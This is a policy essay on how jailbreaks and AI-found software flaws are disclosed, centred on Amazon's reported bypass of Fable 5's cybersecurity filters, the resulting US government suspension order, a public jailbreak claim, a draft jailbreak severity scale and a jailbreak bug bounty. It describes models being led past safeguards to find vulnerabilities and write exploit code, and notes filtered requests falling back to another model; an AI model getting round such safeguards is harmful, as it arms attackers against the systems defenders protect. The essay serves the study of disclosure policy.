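Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. Breit's committee offered physicists something similar in 1940 when it promised to print withheld papers with their original dates. But the dates in Anthropic's ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes, so a reader still has to trust Anthropic about when it found a flaw.

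Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined the ledger in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that the dashboard listed 421 fixes while the ledger showed only 202. Timing may explain part of this gap, since Anthropic reveals most details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends. The difference in severity ratings is more worrying. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

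Glasswing partners fixing their own code had fewer people to coordinate with. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thought the real number was at least five times higher, because it had surveyed only some of the partners. These figures don't show how many flaws were fixed. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) said Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

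### A shorter deadline

In November Anthropic announced that it would publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, starting with reports it sends in January 2027. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the company's reason is that different AI models increasingly find the same flaws. Open-source maintainers had made the same argument against long embargoes since April.

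Anthropic had not been keeping to its old 90-day deadline. It had still not published serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days before publishing. A company that hesitated to publish after 90 days may find it harder to publish after 30, because fewer maintainers will have a fix ready.

Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows for this. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic can extend the deadline further for unusually complex fixes. Anthropic will also generally accept a maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, which is sensible given the gap Garrity found.

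### The Amazon finding

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters also block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

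Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading AI models. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon gave this account. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

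On 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

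Project Zero gives a vendor seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic had at most three days between the release of Fable 5 and the order, and its source says the government gave it an hour and a half.

### A jailbreak claim made in public

Meanwhile, someone known as Pliny the Liberator had publicly claimed to have bypassed the same model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claim, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

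A public post gives attackers and defenders the same information and lets outsiders judge whether the claim is true. Amazon's report gave attackers nothing, but the public had to rely on what Anthropic and the government chose to reveal. By the usual standards of security research, Amazon behaved more responsibly than Pliny, but it was Amazon's report that caused Anthropic's customers to lose access.

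The difference probably came from who made the report. Jassy could speak to the Treasury secretary within a day, and officials had reason to take him seriously because Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and had no obvious interest in harming it. A pseudonymous researcher has neither that access nor that credibility, so the case doesn't show that governments generally react more strongly to private reports than to public ones.

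### Conflicting accounts of the order

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and previously the administration's AI czar, gave the administration's fullest public account. He wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials then issued the order "reluctantly", he said, and would lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

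Unnamed officials gave similar accounts. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites senior White House officials who told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

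Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

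Anthropic's public statements are consistent with Sacks's claim that Amodei declined to withdraw the model. Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix it is harder to assess. Anthropic produced a fix within 18 days, and a company can reasonably say it can't build and test one in 90 minutes. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan mention, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which experts say no developer knows how to build.

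An Amazon spokesperson told reporters only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The statement could mean the government had asked Amazon to examine Fable 5, as an unnamed source told Politico, or it could be a way to avoid the question. Herrera and Nolan describe Jassy bringing up the finding himself.

The Record reports that more than 100 security professionals opposed the order in an open letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, that warned the government about harm from the export controls. Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained. In her view, Fable 5 had done what AI models must do if defenders are to keep up with attackers. Anthropic presumably expected her to be sympathetic, but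 she is a well-known specialist and one of the few outsiders who had seen the evidence.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter used powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems, and American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Cryptographers faced similar uncertainty about export law in the 1970s.

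An administration official told Axios that the government was not worried about other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos. That doesn't answer Anthropic's argument. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report did not show that users could reach Mythos's special abilities. Officials may still have feared that someone who got past the safeguards once could go further. They had little time to find out, mostly because they chose to act quickly.

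The government may also have had reasons for the order that were largely unrelated to Amazon. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos or used the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak. If these reports are right, Jassy's call affected the timing of the order more than the decision to restrict the models.

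### The return of Fable 5

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

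The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. The benefit is less clear, because when the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could reproduce Amazon's results. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the new filter mostly changes which model answers it. The 99% figure also applies only to the reported technique, not to other ways past the safeguards.

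The government kept a role in deciding who gets the least restricted models. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. Applicants for the highest level, which covers testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, must be approved in a review Anthropic conducts with the US government.

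Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest access level, and only if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of each level, using 50 attempts at simulated cyberattacks with Claude Opus 5.5. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded at the lowest level and 34 at the middle one, which is open only to organisations. The restriction is understandable for attacks, but it also makes it harder for independent researchers to check Anthropic's claims about its models.

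### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure this. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

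| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Even experts can do much more than before |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

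If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been dangerous, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account of what weaker models could do. Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, so they would have given it a much higher score. The scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested on other models, but it wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

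The draft lets assessors raise a score if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but not lower it. This helps stop companies from playing down their own flaws. However, Anthropic and its partners wrote the criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommended naming an independent expert to resolve disputes, and the draft doesn't do so.

Under the discoverability score, a jailbreak counts as less severe if trusted reporters keep it secret, which rewards companies for their relationships with those reporters. But this also gives a researcher who thinks a company has underrated a jailbreak an awkward incentive to publish it, since publishing could raise its score.

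### The new reporting programme

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, called this a big change in how seriously companies treat jailbreaks, and noted that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks.

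The programme has no NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so its terms are much closer than those of Anthropic's older bounty to coordinated disclosure in software. Anthropic still has some control over publication, because researchers have to agree on the timing with the company and there is no fixed date after which they may publish without its agreement.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would quickly report significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing. A researcher who privately reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore expect the company to tell the government. This is reasonable for a flaw that threatens power grids or banks, but it departs from ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and the maker decide together who else needs to know.

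### Whether the order will deter reports

Some researchers will probably be more reluctant to report jailbreaks after the order. Someone who finds a minor bypass may not want to risk taking the tool away from every defender who relies on it, and a researcher outside the United States could lose their own access. Colleagues may also disapprove. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, though this was very mild disapproval, and Amazon later worked with Anthropic on the severity scale.

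Other researchers may be more willing to report. When Barton-Cooper told xAI about a universal jailbreak in 2025, he received only an automated reply. After June 2026, a company that ignores such a report has to consider that the researcher could go to the government. Software researchers have similar leverage when they threaten to publish, but threatening to involve officials doesn't require anyone to release a dangerous jailbreak.

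Companies have more reason than researchers to become secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government. A company could also invite fewer outsiders to test its models, or make them sign stricter NDAs, so that fewer findings reach officials. Anthropic did the opposite by opening a new reporting channel, but it was trying to regain the government's approval at the time. Nobody has yet published figures on whether reports rose or fell after the order, so both effects are still predictions.

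The case also weakens a common argument that voluntary restraint keeps the government from imposing something worse. The cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA and the journal editors of 2003 both hoped their restraint would do this. Anthropic had withheld its model, consulted officials and warned the public about the danger, and the government still imposed controls. Sacks even used Anthropic's warnings against it, arguing that if the company wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, it could hardly call a jailbreak of the model minor.

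But the government acted only after Anthropic had relaxed its restraint by releasing Fable 5. For two months, while Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, the government only questioned some of the organisations that had received it. A developer could conclude that withholding a dangerous model is safer than releasing it with safeguards. It could also conclude that describing a model as dangerous invites regulation, and say less about the next one. An unnamed person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release.

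The government could reduce the deterrent effect without giving up its powers. It could tell the developer exactly what the reported flaw is, have independent specialists check it, and give the developer a set time to fix it unless an attack is already under way. Researchers would then have some idea of what their report might lead to before they sent it.
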